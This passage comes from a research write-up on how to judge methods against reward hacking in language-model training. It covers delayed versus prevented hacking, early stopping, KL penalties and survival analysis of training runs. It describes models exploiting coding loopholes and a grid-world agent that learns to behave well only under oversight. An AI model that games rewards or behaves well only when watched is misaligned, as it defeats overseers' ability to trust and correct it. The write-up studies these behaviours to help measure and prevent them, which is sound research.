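In this example, the slowed model has learned only as much by step 100 as the baseline had by step 25, when the baseline wasn't hacking either. If the new method's task score is no higher than the baseline's was just before the baseline began to hack, slower learning is enough to explain why the new method didn't hack.

A clean result also rules out less when the run is short. If the baseline begins to hack at step $t_0$ and the new method is still clean at step $T$, the result rules out only delays in hacking by a factor of less than $T/t_0$. In Wong's coding environment, where unmonitored models usually found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, a clean run of 200 steps rules out delays by a factor of up to about two, and ruling out a factor of eight takes 800 steps.

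Wong and colleagues tested whether run length mattered in one case. Four unmonitored runs on easier problems had not hacked by 400 steps, but might have done so with more training. They continued the runs on easy problems to 800 steps and found only minor differences in hacking and performance, so easier problems seem to have kept some runs from hacking at all. They could not extend their other runs because of cost, so the same question remains open for the monitors and penalties they tested.

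Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, greatly delayed hacking without closing the loophole. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, most of them with a loophole like Wong's, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks. They then used a simulator fitted to some of these runs to choose four new orders for the same training problems. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four orders that were more ordinary. If the comparison had ended after onset under the ordinary orders but before onset under the new ones, reordering the problems would have appeared to prevent hacking rather than just delay it.

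A delay can still be useful, because a developer who watches for hacking and stops when it appears would get almost twice as many training steps from the new orders. But the benefit was modest: the rate of correct code without hacks, measured before hacking began, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

### When a long run flatters the new method

Long runs also inflate gains if the baseline peaks early and training continues. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths with another model as judge. Accuracy started at 37.5% and ended at 1.9% without a penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. A developer who noticed the collapse could have gone back to the original model, so gradient regularization added at most about 30 points to what was available without it, not 66.

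A milder version appears in their experiment on MATH, a harder problem set, with a rule-based reward. They grouped the test questions by how often the untrained model answered similar ones correctly. The table shows accuracy on the group where the untrained model had scored between 20% and 40%.

| Training step | No penalty | Gradient regularization | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0 |
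| 250 | 39.0% | 39.8% | 0.8 |
| 500 | 38.5% | 40.2% | 1.7 |
| 750 | 36.7% | 41.1% | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 41.8% | 4.2 |

The benefit over the baseline is four points after 1,000 steps, but stopping at 250 steps would have shown almost none. The gap is 2.8 points if each method stops at its best checkpoint in the table, so about a third of the final gap comes from the baseline getting worse after its peak. In the trusted-direction experiment, nearly all of the gap came from this kind of decline. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so the exact split is uncertain.

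### Early stopping in a grid world

Early stopping means regularly testing a model on data it doesn't train on and keeping the best checkpoint. It is an even simpler baseline than projection, and in one well-known experiment it recovered most of an elaborate method's advantage.

The experiment comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the method of that name. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 moves. The designers want the agent to go to the diamond, but the reward function distinguishes the two only when the square is under oversight, which may happen as little as 1% of the time. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave well only there.

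The naive baseline gives the agent +1 for reaching a diamond or ghost square, except that reaching a ghost under oversight gives −1. Gradient routing gives the agent two sub-networks, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When the agent reaches a square under oversight, only the matching sub-network learns from the episode. After training, the researchers switch the agent to the diamond sub-network.

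*Gradient Routing* compares the methods after training each for 20,000 steps. With 5% oversight, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. The naive agent had learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts elsewhere. The paper concludes that gradient routing is strictly better than the feasible baselines when oversight is scarce.

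A later reanalysis, posted online, repeated the experiment at 1% oversight with eight seeds per method. The naive baseline's true return rose, peaked and then fell, while gradient routing's return dipped before rising. The baseline's return probably fell because the agent first learns to avoid ghosts in general, and only later learns that a ghost without oversight carries no penalty.

The reanalysis then added early stopping to the naive baseline. It set aside about half of the supervised episodes and checked the agent's return on them during training. At 1% oversight, training stopped once the return had gone 500 steps without improving by at least 0.04, but never before step 1,500. The baseline then finished only a little behind gradient routing. Most of the original gap at this oversight level had come from training the baseline past its peak.

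According to the reanalysis, early stopping cannot close the whole gap between the naive baseline and gradient routing. Gradient routing had the higher peak, and at some levels of oversight it reached a return that the naive baseline never reached at any step. Early stopping also uses up labels. In the reanalysis, 0.4 or 0.5 points of a 1% oversight level were reserved for checking, which left only 0.6 or 0.5 for training. With so few labels, the result depends heavily on which episodes are used for training and which for checking. The reserved episodes must also resemble the situations the agent will face later, which is easy to arrange on a small board but much harder in a realistic task.

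Their comparison at other oversight levels is rougher. They chose the stopping rule's settings at random to avoid favouring their own baseline, and read the other methods' scores off a plot in the original paper, without confidence intervals. They also expect the two methods to produce different kinds of agent, because only gradient routing tries to put each behaviour in a separate part of the network.

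It isn't clear why the stopping rule worked. The reserved episodes were supervised, so an agent that could detect supervision and behaved well only under it would have kept scoring well on them. The rule may have worked because it ended training soon after the score levelled off, before the agent had time to learn to tell supervised episodes from unsupervised ones. A rule that waited longer to stop training might have continued past the peak.

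### Does a KL penalty only stop training early?

The KL penalty may itself be a form of early stopping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained a language model on a small model's score, the proxy reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

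$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. To see the effect of speed alone, suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and that ordinary training reaches $d = 9$ after 200 steps while another method moves half as fast along the same curve.

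| Steps | True reward, ordinary training | True reward, half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 1.79 |
| 400 | −2.81 | 1.09 |

The slower method loses at 80 steps and wins easily at 200 and 400, although both have exactly the same peak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the strength of a KL penalty and found that the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the reward settle earlier but did not raise it at any given distance, so they compared its effect to early stopping. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

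*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve also fits methods that learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that when the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond about $K = \log M$, allowing more divergence brings no more true reward and may reduce it. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so a stopping point that suits a small dataset may be far too early for a large one.

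Ackermann and colleagues got a different result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's. They stopped every method early in their instruction-following experiment, so a KL penalty should have made no difference if it only had the same effect as early stopping. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model won 27.6% of comparisons with a KL penalty and 21.7% without one, and it won 29.2% with gradient regularization. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting win rate of 12.8% when trained without a penalty, but reached 16.9% with the KL penalty.

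Selection could explain part of this. Ackermann and colleagues tried five strengths of the KL penalty on each of these two models and kept the best, while training without a penalty had no strength to tune. But they tried only two strengths on the 3-billion-parameter model, and the penalty still gained 8.6 points. Stopping a run early and using a KL penalty are evidently not always interchangeable, so a new method against reward hacking should be compared with both.

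### Rankings that reverse during training

The same problem affects comparisons of optimizers for pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, even though no reward hacking is involved. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported that many such alternatives train up to twice as fast. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest model. Tuning the learning rate alone made one widely used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many papers had claimed over it.

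The optimizers' rankings also changed during training. Their loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell, which usually happens towards the end of a run. Some settings gave a fast early improvement that later levelled off. The best optimizer also depended on how much data the whole run used. Muon led when the models were trained on one to four times a standard amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter), but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

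Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only final checkpoints, which makes sense for pretraining because the loss normally keeps falling until the end. The advice doesn't carry over directly to reward hacking, where the final checkpoint may come long after a collapse. It is better there to report two scores for each method, one at the end of training and one at a checkpoint chosen with held-out data. Their results do give reason for caution about halfway checkpoints, since a model at step 200 of a 400-step run still has a high learning rate and isn't equivalent to a model that finished a 200-step run. Extending a finished run has a similar problem if its learning rate has already fallen close to zero, because the model may avoid reward hacking only by no longer changing.

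The ranking of two safety methods can also change during training. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation prompting suppressed hacking faster than penalties did, but it also held down the true reward early in training. The true reward only partly recovered with inoculation prompting, whereas with penalties it recovered and kept improving. Inoculation prompting would have looked better in a short study that scored only hacking, but penalties would have looked better in a longer one that also scored the true reward.

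### Choosing a fair point of comparison

The most direct way to tell prevention from delay is to run the baseline until it fails and the new method for several times as long. If that takes too much compute, a researcher can compare the models at equal task gain instead of equal steps, for example by measuring how often each model hacks when it first solves 20% of held-out problems with the loophole closed. In the example of the method that learns four times more slowly, both models would have the same hacking rate, so the method would no longer appear to prevent hacking.

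Another option is to compare models at an equal KL divergence from the starting model. This works well for comparing different settings of one training algorithm, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using it to compare different algorithms. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is only $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for a similar improvement. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward.

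Because projection changes the direction in which a model moves, two models that have moved the same distance may not have learned the same amount. A model can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small change in the right direction can alter its behaviour a great deal.

Projection can also shorten the updates, especially if it keeps only a few trusted directions. Adam cancels a uniform reduction but not an uneven one, so the researcher should measure how far the weights move at each step. A good control is ordinary training with the learning rate lowered until its steps are as short as the projected run's. If the control avoids the unwanted behavior for as long and learns as much of the task, the choice of direction added nothing.

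This control is separate from tuning, so each method in the main comparison still needs its own learning-rate search. Ackermann and colleagues tried three rates for each method in their instruction-following experiments, and gradient regularization did best at a higher rate than the other methods. In Wen and colleagues' study, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased most of its lead over another optimizer.

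### Reporting time to failure

Reporting the step at which each run failed requires deciding how to treat runs that didn't fail. Statisticians call a run censored if it is still clean when training ends. If training ends at step 400, a censored run would fail only after that step, if at all.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva instead record the last step as the onset for these runs, which can make a finished run look like a failure. One of their training recipes lowered the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003. When they used five of its ten runs to predict the onset in the other five, the error was exactly zero for both the median and the 20th percentile. Probably almost none of the ten runs hacked, and nearly all were assigned the same final step. If so, lowering the learning rate was enough on its own to make hacking disappear from the experiment. Including this recipe also makes their simulator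 look more accurate, because the simulator predicted it perfectly. Without it, the simulator's average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which is standard in medical research on survival, handles censored runs correctly. It estimates the share of runs still clean after step $t$ as

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{f_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the number of runs that fail at step $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still running and clean just before it. Suppose one of five runs hacks at step 80, the researcher needs the hardware and ends a clean run at step 120, another run hacks at step 160, and two are still clean at step 400. At step 80, one run in five fails, which leaves 80%. At step 160, one of the three remaining runs fails, so the estimate falls to $0.8 \times \tfrac23$, or 53%. Counting the interrupted run as a success would give 60%, and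 leaving it out would give 50%. With only five runs, all of these estimates are very uncertain.

The researcher can plot a survival curve for each method and compare the curves with a log-rank test, which uses the order of the failures as well as their number. If fewer than half the runs fail by step 400, the researcher should report the median time to failure as "more than 400 steps" instead of 400.

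Researchers need to define failure in advance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva count a run as hacking once half of all answers are hacks, while Wong and colleagues do so once hacks outnumber correct answers, which can happen much earlier on hard problems. Wong and colleagues also count a run as failed if its rate of correct answers drops below half the untrained model's. Without a rule like this, a method could get a perfect survival curve by breaking the model so that it produces neither solutions nor hacks.
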